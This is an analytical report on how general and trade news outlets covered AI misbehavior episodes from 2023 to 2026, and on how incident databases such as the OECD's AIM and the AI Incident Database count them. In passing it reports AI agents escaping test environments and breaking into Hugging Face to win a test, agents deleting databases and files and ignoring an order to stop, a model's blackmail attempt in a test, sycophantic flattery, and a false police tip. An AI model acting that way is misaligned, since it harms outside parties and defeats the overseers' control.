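The timings in the table don't support the migration claim. Every story reached a general outlet within five days, and two took no more than one day, which is about the lag Vliegenthart and Walgrave measured between Belgian news outlets in the 1990s. Both five-day gaps ran from a Friday to a Wednesday, so a weekend accounts for part of the delay. In 2023, Fortune took about two days to report the argument over the Avatar film, and the Times column appeared nine days after Microsoft announced the new Bing. The 2025 stories don't look slow by comparison.

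The four episodes differ more clearly in reach than in speed. The flattery and Replit stories took the same time to get from first post to general news, but the flattery story was on CNN and in a national British newspaper, while the Replit story reached general readers only through a small site and a local one. The Replit story stayed mostly with trade and business readers, and the other three spread well beyond them.

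Because some placements are unknown, a weaker form of the claim could still be true. Unlike the Times' front-page Bing story, the 2025 stories may have appeared only in the technology sections of general outlets, where fewer people would see them. Where a section is visible, as with Fortune, The Independent and the CNN article, it is technology or business. But many front-page stories are also filed under technology online, so settling the matter would require checking printed pages and broadcast transcripts.

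### The type of event against the year

All four stories broke within twelve weeks, so the year cannot explain why their coverage differed. The type of event explains the difference better. As sorting predicts, two public products with famous owners received broad coverage in 2025, like Bing in 2023, while a private customer's loss received narrow coverage.

Anthropic's report fits less neatly because no reporter could repeat the test. The story still spread through the general press in a day because the company vouched for it. A company has little reason to invent a blackmail attempt by its own model, so the disclosure made the story credible, as the full transcript had for Roose.

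In the other cases, general outlets may have been waiting for the company to confirm the problem. The CNN and Independent headlines were about OpenAI withdrawing the update, Fortune's was about Altman promising a fix, and Bloomberg's and Semafor's were about xAI removing posts. Users had made much the same complaint about ChatGPT for weeks after the March 27 update without getting that kind of attention. But the flattery had also become more extreme by late April, so the company's response doesn't fully explain the coverage.

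This explanation has exceptions. Replit's chief executive responded publicly, yet the story stayed small. Anthropic also disclosed the Mythos escapes itself, but they seem to have drawn far less notice than the blackmail. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the victim was again a company, yet the break-in got wide coverage, so a private loss does not always keep a story small.

The type of episode also overlaps with fame. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users and Grok was associated with Musk, whereas few people outside the software business had heard of Replit. The four episodes include only one customer's loss and one company test, so the effects of type and fame can't be separated. The traces also include no 2023 counterpart for either of those two events. Only the public products can be compared directly between the two years, and general outlets picked up those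 stories in both.

### What the choice of cases hides

These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so it was almost certain that general news had covered all of them. The Replit deletion is number 1152 in the AI Incident Database, which suggests that the database already held more than a thousand entries by then. Specialist records also include episodes that general news did not cover.

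The same bias affects the comparison by type, and private losses as a whole probably get less coverage than the table suggests. The customer in the Replit deletion had a following on X and posted the evidence as it happened, so the loss was unusually well documented. A typical customer whose agent deletes a database has no such audience and little wish to advertise the mistake.

A fair estimate of how often general news picks up such episodes would require sampling episodes from forums and newsletters in 2023 and 2025, including the dull ones, and looking for each in general news. Until someone does this, the four traces show only that general outlets were still covering some AI misbehavior in 2025, and do not rule out that those outlets were missing more of it than before.

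## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and smaller agent accidents: why coverage differed in 2026

The 2025 episodes differed in too many ways to show why editors took up a story. In 2026, several stories were about the same kind of system, the AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. All of these agents did damage or acted without permission, but coverage ranged from reports by three international news agencies to a single item on a computer hardware site.

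In the largest case, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In most of the smaller cases, agents deleted data. One wiped a software company's database, and others deleted a law professor's lecture notes and 48,000 of a user's files.

### Two disclosures, five days apart

The first public source is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, a blog post of July 16, 2026, about an intrusion the previous weekend. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model powered it. The attacker had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face had informed law enforcement. Two early commenters under the post compared the attack to the plots of *Terminator* films.

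The earliest dated news reports appeared on Monday, July 20. *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026) summarized the post for SecurityBrief UK, a trade site for security managers. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026), the first report in the general news, described the attack as one of the first documented cases of its kind. It also reported that safety filters on leading commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, so the company used a Chinese model. That detail mattered mostly to people who defend computer networks.

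On Tuesday, July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible for the break-in, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". The announcement's title described OpenAI and Hugging Face partnering to address a security incident during a model evaluation. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune that the blog post contained "bombshell news" despite its innocuous title.

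News outlets reported the story quickly despite the title. Fortune published *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) that afternoon, and Axios published *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) the same day. A link in ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates a Reuters report to July 21, and a link in *To ace a hacking test, AI broke out* (Toohey, 2026) gives the same date for a New York Times article.

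The trade press did not get the story earlier than general news outlets. The payments-industry site PYMNTS published *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) at 8:08 p.m. Eastern time, and Engadget published Moon's *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (2026) shortly before midnight. On July 22, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried the story, as did Deutsche Welle in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), which drew on AP, AFP and Reuters. The Washington Examiner published Rowe's *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into machine learning company Hugging Face* (2026) at 12:32 p.m. Eastern time that day. Fox Business and public radio followed on July 23, and TIME and the general-interest blog Boing Boing on July 24.

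Reporters kept finding new material. Fortune (2026) confirmed a Reuters report of July 28 that the agents had also reached Modal Labs, another technology company. Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised. In earlier accounts, the number of agents was one or two, but in August METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that roughly 700 had taken part in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

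The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then retold the technical reports as the rise of three successive "AI civilisations". The retelling went viral, and the Brussels mathematician Ann Dooms discussed it in the Belgian newspaper De Tijd, according to her university, VUB. Public television aired an explanatory interview on September 3. The story also reached outlets far removed from AI safety forums, including the celebrity news site Baller Alert, which published an explainer on September 14.

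Coverage of the incident lasted at least eight weeks. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, received more emails from his audience about it than about any other recent AI story.

### The deletions

On Saturday, April 25, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted a long account on X of how Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, had deleted his company's live database and its backups in nine seconds the day before. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and customers. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, in what he called a confession.

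The OECD's incident monitor had an entry two days later, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which reported a 30-hour outage. The French technology site Numerama published *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) on April 28. The title, "It's entirely this guy's fault", was a fair summary of online opinion about Crane. Tech.co, another technology site, followed a day later with *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), and Tom's Hardware also covered the story in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

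The Verge's short item *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers not to rely on a chatbot's description of its own actions. It ended by noting that PocketOS had eventually recovered the data "and everyone is vibe coding once again." The sources consulted for this report include no coverage by a national newspaper or broadcaster, though some may exist.

Other accidents received less coverage. An agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). In September, TechRadar's *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The AI Incident Database lists an agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails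 of Summer Yue, a director at Meta whose job is to keep AI systems in line with human intentions, even though she had told it to stop.

| Case | First-hand source | Outlets that took it up | Record in incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 | Axios and Mitchell, July 20; news agencies, newspapers, radio and television after OpenAI's admission | At least 9 OECD entries; 12 AIID reports by late July |
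| PocketOS database | Crane's post on X, April 25 | Baba Aissa, April 28; Mallett, April 29; Tom's Hardware and The Verge | 1 OECD entry |
| Meta director's emails | Not traced | Not traced | 1 AIID report by late July |
| Law professor's notes | Not traced | Tom's Hardware | Not traced |
| 48,000 files | Not traced; Reddit users discussed it | Fadilpašić, September 27 | Not traced |

The AI Incident Database's counts are rough, but 12 reports to one is a wide gap. The OECD's nine entries exaggerate the size of the large case because its monitor split one event and its aftermath into several incidents. One entry, *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), attributes the break-in to trials of a new product feature. Two October cases, the reported deletion of a television season's edit and Anthropic's disclosure that its agents had sent police a false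 murder tip, would be useful in the table, but no dated series of reports has turned up for either.

### Why one story spread

Most of the facts that could explain the wide coverage of the break-in were public by July 16. Hugging Face had said that an AI agent carried out the attack from start to finish, in many thousands of separate actions, and that the company had reported it to the police. For five days, Axios and the security press covered the story, but dated reports show hardly any other coverage. Then OpenAI disclosed its involvement, and within about a day news agencies and newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic were covering the story.

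That timing is the best evidence that a company's admission matters for coverage, but the admission also changed the story. Until July 21, the story was that an unknown attacker had used AI to break into a company, which security experts had long expected. Afterward, it was that the maker of ChatGPT had lost control of its own models, which had been trying to cheat on a test. The second story is more newsworthy, and an editor might have run it even without the company's confirmation.

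Admissions don't always attract attention, either. On July 20, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident. It had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios mentioned this in one sentence near the end of its report on Hugging Face. The Mythos escapes drew just as little notice. In both cases the company admitted the behavior, but nobody outside the company had suffered a loss.

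An incident that harms outsiders may still get little coverage if the AI company doesn't acknowledge it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a hacker who used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, and stole hundreds of millions of records. The essay calls the case "wildly under-reported" and notes that the details came from little-known security firms rather than from Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because a person misused the AI, but the harm was much greater than at Hugging Face. The PocketOS deletion also hurt outsiders, because rental firms could not run their businesses without the software.

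The combination of an outside victim and a famous company's admission fits the differences in coverage better than either feature alone. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins soon afterward, but those cases can't test the idea because editors already knew by then what such a disclosure meant.

Who people blamed also depended on the victim. Online commenters told Crane that the loss was his own fault, and TechRadar reported that Reddit users said much the same about the 48,000 files. Someone who gives an agent access to valuable data accepts a risk, so the story of the loss becomes a lesson in making backups. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, which left only OpenAI and its models to blame.

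Scale seems to have affected coverage less than one would expect. METR's figure of 700 agents revived the story in August, but the first headlines were about one or two models. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and warned that the same behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) raised similar fears about utilities and banks. Reporters focused on the harm that such agents might do next. PocketOS's customers suffered more than most users of Hugging Face, but their loss did not suggest a danger to the wider public.

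Official reaction came too late to explain the first wave of coverage. A House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general sent letters to OpenAI on August 3, 13 days after the admission. The letters probably helped keep the story in the news, as did a state inquiry described in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

Earlier stories helped the break-in get coverage but hurt coverage of the deletions. After years of warnings, reporters could fit the break-in into a familiar story at once. According to Newport, the AP wrote that "to be fair, James Cameron did warn us", a reference to the director of *The Terminator*, and called the event a told-you-so moment for researchers. The deletions followed a pattern set by Replit's agent in July 2025, in which an agent destroys something in seconds and then apologizes. Tech.co and TechRadar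 both put the apology in their headlines, five months apart. Because the pattern was familiar, technology sites could easily write up new cases and newspapers could easily skip them.

### Whether "rogue" was the wrong story

Hundreds of headlines said the OpenAI models had gone rogue, according to *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a newsletter essay from Cybernetic Forests. The word "rogue" does not explain why the break-in got more coverage than smaller accidents, because Tom's Hardware also used it for the agents that deleted PocketOS's database and the professor's notes. But it started an argument about whether the public was learning the right thing.

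Heidy Khlaaf made the best-known objection. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, and used to work on safety at OpenAI. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argued that OpenAI had built models able to attack computer systems, given them an impossible task and the tools for attacks, and then failed to secure or monitor the place where they ran. In her view, the models pursued the objective OpenAI had trained into them, so talk of scheming or cheating wrongly attributes intent to them. She argued that such talk also benefits OpenAI, because it shifts the blame to the models and makes them look powerful.

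Khlaaf argued that a security researcher whose experimental worm escaped onto the internet would be in serious trouble, and nobody would accept that the worm had decided to leave. She also said that a badly built nuclear plant can run out of control, as Chernobyl did, without being intelligent. She criticized METR for drawing dramatic conclusions from incomplete evidence, since it had seen the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs. She wanted compulsory government audits in which the company does not choose its auditor.

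Several people had made parts of this case within days. On July 22 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some experts thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology, and cited Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI was in effect saying "it's not us to blame, it's the model". Newport blamed the incident on sloppiness and cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings that its methods could lead to a breakaway hack. Alan Woodward, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, answered no when asked whether the agent had run amok.

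Casey Newton answered critics of this kind in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, written the week after OpenAI's admission. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, agreed that humanlike language can excuse the people who build AI systems. But he argued that the labs are responsible for their models' behavior even though they do not fully control them. OpenAI left its models unattended for days. They broke into another company because training had taught them to reach objectives by whatever means worked, though nobody had programmed them to attack it. Newton also rejected the charge that the affair was marketing, saying that no publicity could be worth the risk of a model that attacks other companies.

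The mathematician Haggstrom went further in *Going rogue*, calling the claim that the models didn't go rogue "deeply misleading". He accepted that they were still pursuing their assigned goal of maximizing a test score and had never replaced it with one of their own. But he thought this supported his view, because a classic thought experiment about dangerous AI follows much the same course. A reader who replied to Newport named the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that wreaks havoc without malice by single-mindedly pursuing the goal it was given.

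Khlaaf is persuasive about responsibility. "Rogue" invites readers to picture a rebellion, and they may never ask why OpenAI wasn't watching. Her argument is weaker on control. The models attacked because they were pursuing the objective they had been given, but that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI chose the attack or could have predicted its target. Khlaaf herself said that OpenAI had not wanted to hack Hugging Face. Whether or not "rogue" is the right word, the agents acted against their makers' intentions, so the break-in counts as a misbehavior episode.

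The dispute also bears on the migration claim. Khlaaf complained that headlines everywhere told the wrong story, which is close to the opposite of complaining that the press had stopped telling it. General outlets also reported the objection, including The Philadelphia Inquirer a day after OpenAI's admission and NPR on July 23, in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. People who followed the news closely could learn of both the incident and the argument against its framing, but most members of one set of focus groups had not heard of the break-in, and presumably had not heard of the dispute either.

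### What 2026 means for a claim about 2025

General outlets reported OpenAI's admission of the break-in within hours, before some technology sites did, so stories about AI misbehavior had not moved permanently to those sites. They may have moved there temporarily, with general outlets covering few such stories in 2025 and then resuming.

The PocketOS deletion in 2026 closely resembles the Replit deletion in 2025, down to the agent's written confession and the recovered data, so comparing their coverage is a rough test of that reply. If editors in 2025 had been unusually uninterested in AI misbehavior, the PocketOS deletion should have been covered more widely, but it doesn't seem to have been. Fortune and a small general news site covered the Replit deletion, while the coverage found for PocketOS is all from technology sites. Two cases are very few, and the second may have drawn less coverage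 because it was a repeat. Still, the comparison suggests that the type of event mattered more than the year, as the sorting explanation predicts.

The Hugging Face break-in has no counterpart in 2025, so nobody can say how editors would have treated one that year. The closest case, Claude's blackmail test, harmed no one but still reached general news within a day. Supporting the claim for 2025 alone would require a case in which a well-known company admitted that its AI had harmed an outsider and general outlets did not cover it.

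## Counts of coverage: more reports, and a steady or smaller share of AI news

The episodes traced so far were famous enough to trace, so we can learn little from them about how much coverage AI failures get in an ordinary month. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, keeps the largest running count. Its incident monitor, AIM, held about 19,660 entries on December 5, 2026. The OECD writes on its *AIM* page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". If the migration claim were right, both the amount of attention and the share would fall.

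### How AIM turns articles into incidents

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) starts with Event Registry, a news platform that handles more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those on the same story into an "event". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM takes only events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning, generative AI or facial recognition. About 1,000 events a day have such a tag.

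Language models then sort these events. A small model reads a summary of each one and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. An event is an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm. The models also label each article separately, and the event takes the majority label. For example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm.

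Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar ones already in AIM and merges it with any that match. AIM then adds further articles to the entry for four days. Later articles are likely to form a separate entry, which helps explain why the break-in at Hugging Face has at least nine entries.

AIM therefore counts events, so one with thousands of articles counts the same as one with three, unless the story lasts long enough to be split into more than one event. The total shows how many different events reached the news but is a poor guide to how prominently any of them appeared.

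The total also includes much that isn't misbehavior. Of 18 entries dated December 4 and 5, 2026, at least 11 were hazards, including Tesla's plans for self-driving cars, two entries about a fall in the price of Bitcoin, and a warning from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Most of the incidents involved people misusing AI for scams, exam cheating or copying designs. Only one of the 18 entries concerned systems acting against their makers' intentions. It was about European investigations into AI agents that escaped their test environments. This sample covers only two days, but it shows how the total could rise while coverage of misbehavior fell.

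### The growth in volume

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyzes AIM's records. According to one summary of the study, the monthly average rose from 92 incidents in 2022 to 324 in 2025, about 3.5 times as many. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar figure for AIM's 2025 intake, roughly 330 a month.

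Growth seems to have sped up since. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 14,530 incidents and hazards in about May 2026. The total on December 5 was about 5,100 higher, an increase of more than 700 entries a month, though some may be older events that the OECD has only recently labeled.

The 2022 figure is less secure because the OECD changed its method in November 2024. Until then it used older machine learning techniques, and it has since been relabeling earlier entries. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) used 3,494 records collected in October 2024, just before the change. It reports an average of 12.0 incidents a month from January 2014 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 95.9 a month in the 23 months afterward. The paper gives this as a 4.6-fold increase,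 but the second average is about eight times the first.

Those older records contain 1,288 incidents for the whole period before ChatGPT. An average of 92 a month would put about 1,000 of them in the first eleven months of 2022, leaving very few for the previous eight years. More likely, relabeling added incidents to 2022. Both versions of the data show a steep rise, but a growth rate calculated from one year in the old version and another in the new would be meaningless.

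AIID, whose editors review submissions by hand, provides a rough check. TIME reported that the number of incidents in the database grew by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. The AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, counted 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the security company RockCyber. Together, these figures also imply growth of about 3.5 times between 2022 and 2025. The agreement supports the upward trend, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both databases draw on many of the same news reports.

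AIID's more recent intake has hardly changed. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 108 new incidents from November 2025 through January 2026, and the AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 in the next three months. This plateau may reflect the limited capacity of a small editorial team more than the supply of news. The later batch did include a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents, the kind of system behind most of the 2026 episodes.

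### What a database count leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count mixes at least three things: how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. Researchers must separate these to tell whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The migration claim is about how readily incidents are reported, and growth in AI use can hide changes in that. If AI use multiplies, general outlets can publish more incident stories every year while covering a shrinking share of incidents.

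An event must also pass six filters before it enters a database. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognize AI as the cause. A record of it has to exist and survive, and reach a person who reports it. The database has to pick up that report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The chances of passing each filter multiply, so small differences at each one become large differences at the end. An event with a 90 percent chance at each filter has a 53 percent chance of entering the database, while one with a 50 percent chance at each has less than a 2 percent chance.

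Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture dramatic, novel harms to English-speaking consumers. Their example is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and prompts a company statement, much like the Bing and Grok episodes. At the other extreme is a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Its owners replace it before anyone names the problem. A fault that engineers notice and fix inside a company would usually go unreported, however serious it was.

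The same researchers show how much a count depends on cleaning the data. They searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In AIM, where they counted only American incidents, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. AIID had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but some of the 12 were safety tests or general accounts.

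Most of those 77 entries are noise in a study of harm, but many are useful for measuring coverage, because readers can also come across stories about lawsuits or the wider problem. The entries suggest that news coverage of chatbots and self-harm grew enormously in 2025, the year misbehavior stories are supposed to have left the general press.

AIM's counts don't show which part of the press produced the reports. AIM has an entry for the deletion of PocketOS's database, for example, although all the coverage found for it is from technology sites. A story that moved from newspapers to the trade press would therefore stay in AIM's total. Only a move to newsletters, forums and posts on X would reduce the total, because AIM collects only from news outlets. The rise in volume counts against the claim that reporting has moved to those channels, but it may still have moved from newspapers to the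 trade press.

### How the share can fall while the number rises

AIM's share is the number of incidents divided by the number of AI events that Event Registry detects. In the abstract of a talk at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that this share "remains stable". The OECD now says the share has gone down, which may refer to a different period or describe the same small decline more bluntly.

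If incidents grew 3.5 times and their share of AI news held steady, AI news also grew 3.5 times. If the share fell by a tenth, AI news grew about 3.9 times, and if it fell by a quarter, about 4.7 times. Any fall in the share means other AI news, such as product launches, investment and politics, grew faster than news of harm.

Labeling errors could make the share look steadier than it is. The OECD estimates about ten incidents and hazards a day, so roughly 990 of the 1,000 daily AI events are unrelated to harm. If the models wrongly accepted one in a hundred of those, they would add about ten false entries a day, as many as the estimated number of real ones. Checking individual articles presumably catches many of these errors. The remaining errors would grow in step with AI news, keeping the measured share steadier even if the true share were falling.

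To illustrate the effect on readers with invented numbers, suppose a news site publishes 1,000 AI stories in 2022 and 4,000 in 2025, and its home page has room for 50 of them each year. Suppose also that each incident gets one story, and that editors choose incident stories for the home page in proportion to their share of AI stories.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI stories published | 1,000 | 4,000 |
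| Incident stories published | 40 | 140 |
| Incident stories per hundred AI stories | 4 | 3.5 |
| Incident stories among the 50 on the home page | 2 | 1.75 |
| Chance that a given incident reaches the home page | 5% | 1.25% |

Readers of the whole site see more incident stories in 2025, but the number of incidents that don't reach the home page rises from 38 in 2022 to about 138 in 2025. A specialist who follows every incident could easily conclude that editors had lost interest in AI failures, even though they gave these failures almost the same share of the space.

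If the growth explanation is right, a typical incident in 2025 may have been less likely to get prominent coverage than one in 2022, even if editors' standards never changed. That depends on how much space general outlets gave AI news as it grew, which AIM doesn't measure.

The OECD study sorts incidents and hazards into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. It finds that some themes took a growing share of coverage, some took a declining share, and some came and went. The summary that gives the monthly averages also describes a spike in chatbot stories, then a fall and a return. A fall in a theme's share need not mean fewer stories, because the total was growing. Between 2022 and 2025, a theme's monthly number of incidents would have fallen only if its share had dropped by more than about 72 percent.

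Chatbot stories are the closest match in AIM to the Bing episode, so their fall is the finding most favorable to the migration claim. But the stories later returned, which fits a temporary dip better than a permanent move.

### Which outlets publish the stories

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* has the best available breakdown by outlet, covering articles on the negative effects of AI from January 2022 through October 2024. Of its 7,983 American articles, 836 came from Forbes and 366 from The New York Times. Seven business titles, including Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC, published 39 percent of the total, and Wired and Mashable published another 10 percent. The general outlets among the 18 largest American sources, including The Washington Post, The New York Times, NBC News, NPR and CNN, published 24 percent.

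An American who followed only general news would therefore have missed much of this coverage as early as 2022 to 2024. This makes it less likely that the general press covered AI's failures thoroughly in 2023 and then stopped. CJR's count of television coverage from 2023, which put CNBC ahead of the cable news channels, is consistent with this, but a single count can't show a trend.

In Britain, by contrast, The Guardian, The Telegraph, The Independent and The Times published 72 percent of 2,114 articles, and The Guardian alone published 803. In India, The Times of India and the broadcaster NDTV published 76 percent of 1,255 articles. The business press's large role may be particular to the United States, or may result from how the researchers gathered their articles.

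The study began with 921,057 links from GDELT, a database of the world's online news, and kept the 178,172 that came from outlets on a list compiled by Media Cloud, a project that archives online news for research. The software could retrieve only 31,252 of these, or 17.5 percent, because the others had disappeared or were behind a paywall or a sign-up page. A language model then picked out the articles that described at least one negative effect. The New York Times has a strict paywall, so its 366 articles may be a severe undercount, and the totals don't show whether it published less than Forbes or only blocked the software more often.

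Only about 20 percent of the American articles mentioned AI safety, failures or limitations, a category that includes both chatbots with easily broken safeguards and predictions of human extinction. The researchers pooled almost three years of articles into one total that ends in October 2024, so the table can't show whether any outlet's coverage rose or fell.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists the sites with the most reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of about May 2024. The Guardian came first with 143, followed by The Verge with 95 and The New York Times with 94.

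| Outlet | Articles in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* | Reports in AIID, from Agarwal and Nene |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes | 836 | Not among the leading sources |
| The Guardian | 803 | 143 |
| Fortune | 593 | Not among the leading sources |
| The Washington Post | 503 | 71 |
| Wired | 435 | 69 |
| The New York Times | 366 | 94 |
| The Verge | Not among the leading sources | 95 |

The business titles that dominate the American article count are missing from the top of AIID's list, where general newspapers, the BBC and Reuters appear alongside technology magazines. One reason is that Forbes and Fortune write a lot about AI and jobs, which AIID would rarely count as an incident. AIID's list also partly reflects what a few people read, because four named contributors had supplied about half of its incidents. Neither ranking is a neutral measure of who covers AI's failures, and a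 researcher could support opposite conclusions about the general press by choosing one or the other.

### Why reports per incident do not measure attention

AIID attaches news reports to each incident, but their number may not be a reliable measure of the incident's fame. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents with 4,743 reports. Each incident had between 1 and 58 reports, with an average of about five. They decided against using the number of reports per incident as a key factor in their analysis.

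Their reason was how reports arrive. The original idea was that many people would submit articles about incidents that interested them, so a large number of reports would show wide interest. In practice, one prolific submitter often collects most of the reports on an incident. One such submitter told the researchers that the search ended when new articles stopped adding anything interesting or time ran out.

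This habit makes large and small stories look closer in size than they are. Suppose 2,000 outlets print the same news agency report about one episode, while eight technology sites each investigate another. A submitter who stops when articles repeat might file three reports on the first episode and eight on the second. The Hugging Face break-in has 12 reports and the deleted emails at Meta have one, which probably reflects a real gap in coverage, but the true ratio could be hundreds to one.

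The number of incidents per year has a similar weakness. AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, and *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the dip to a limitation in data collection, not to a real decline in incidents. This matters for the migration claim because 2022 is the natural starting point for measuring later growth, and an artificially low count that year makes the growth look steeper than it was.

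### A count that could settle the matter

None of these sources tracks whether and how the same outlets covered comparable episodes from 2023 to 2026. Such a study would need a fixed list of outlets, perhaps a dozen general newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters, with similar numbers of trade publications and specialist channels. Researchers would have to use licensed archives so that paywalls did not exclude relevant newspapers. For each outlet and quarter, they would count all stories, AI stories and AI misbehavior stories to measure both volume and share from the same records.

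The episodes should come from places where they appear before newspapers report them, such as Reddit, LessWrong, Hacker News and the documents that AI companies publish with new models. AIM would not work as a source because every event in it has already been in the news. Researchers would draw episodes at random from each year and match them by type, how well known the company is, whether reporters could test the system themselves, whether the company admitted the fault, and whether anyone outside the company suffered a loss.

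If general outlets reported 20 percent of episodes in 2023 and 10 percent in 2025, researchers would need a sample of about 200 episodes from each year for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a smaller change would require many more.

For every episode, the study would record whether a general outlet picked it up, how many days that took, and how many further stories followed within, say, two months. It would also record the page number of print stories, the home-page position of online stories in copies archived at fixed hours of the day, and the minutes of airtime in broadcast transcripts. Coders judging an episode's type and seriousness should not know its year, because their expectations about 2025 could affect the matching.

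Data on story placement would show whether general outlets moved misbehavior stories from the front page to the technology section, which the four episodes of 2025 did not settle. Tracking the same measures into 2026 would show whether any such move was temporary. Counting the months before and after July separately would keep the Hugging Face break-in from dominating the 2026 figures.

The OECD could start part of this work now by publishing a table of outlets for every year since 2022, since AIM already links each entry to the articles behind it. The table would not include data on placement or matched episodes, but it would show whether the growth in reported incidents came from newspapers and broadcasters or from technology and business sites.

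## Who kept track: incident editors, newsletters, forums and posts on X

Specialists kept records of AI misbehavior throughout the period, as the migration claim requires. But few people do this work, and the kinds of events they record have changed.

### The incident editors

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, but Agarwal and Nene found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70 percent of its 657 incidents by May 2024. Daniel Atherton, now the database's lead editor, had submitted 149, Khoa Lam 93 and Kate Perkins 21, which together make up 40 percent of the total. All three co-wrote a 2023 post for the database's blog about the editors' work. Of the other submitters, "Anonymous", with 96 incidents, may be many people, and AIAAIC, with 25, is another public collection of AI incidents. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what its own editors find.

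The editors also publish roundups of new incidents. Janet Schwartz and Lam wrote them monthly in early 2023, but the AI Incident Database blog has none for the second half of that year. Atherton took over in March 2024. The roundups were monthly at first, then came out every two months, and have come out every three since autumn 2025. They have grown from 26 incidents in February 2023 to 148 for May through July 2026, or about 49 a month.

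A roundup partly reflects what one editor decided to look up. In August 2026 Atherton explained that reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election had prompted a search through the local press for earlier incidents that media abroad had barely noticed. Kosovo made up 15 of the 148 incidents in that batch, more than the 11 that Atherton filed under agents and cybersecurity. Atherton warned readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The Kosovo cases also show that an incident can be general news in one country and get little coverage elsewhere.

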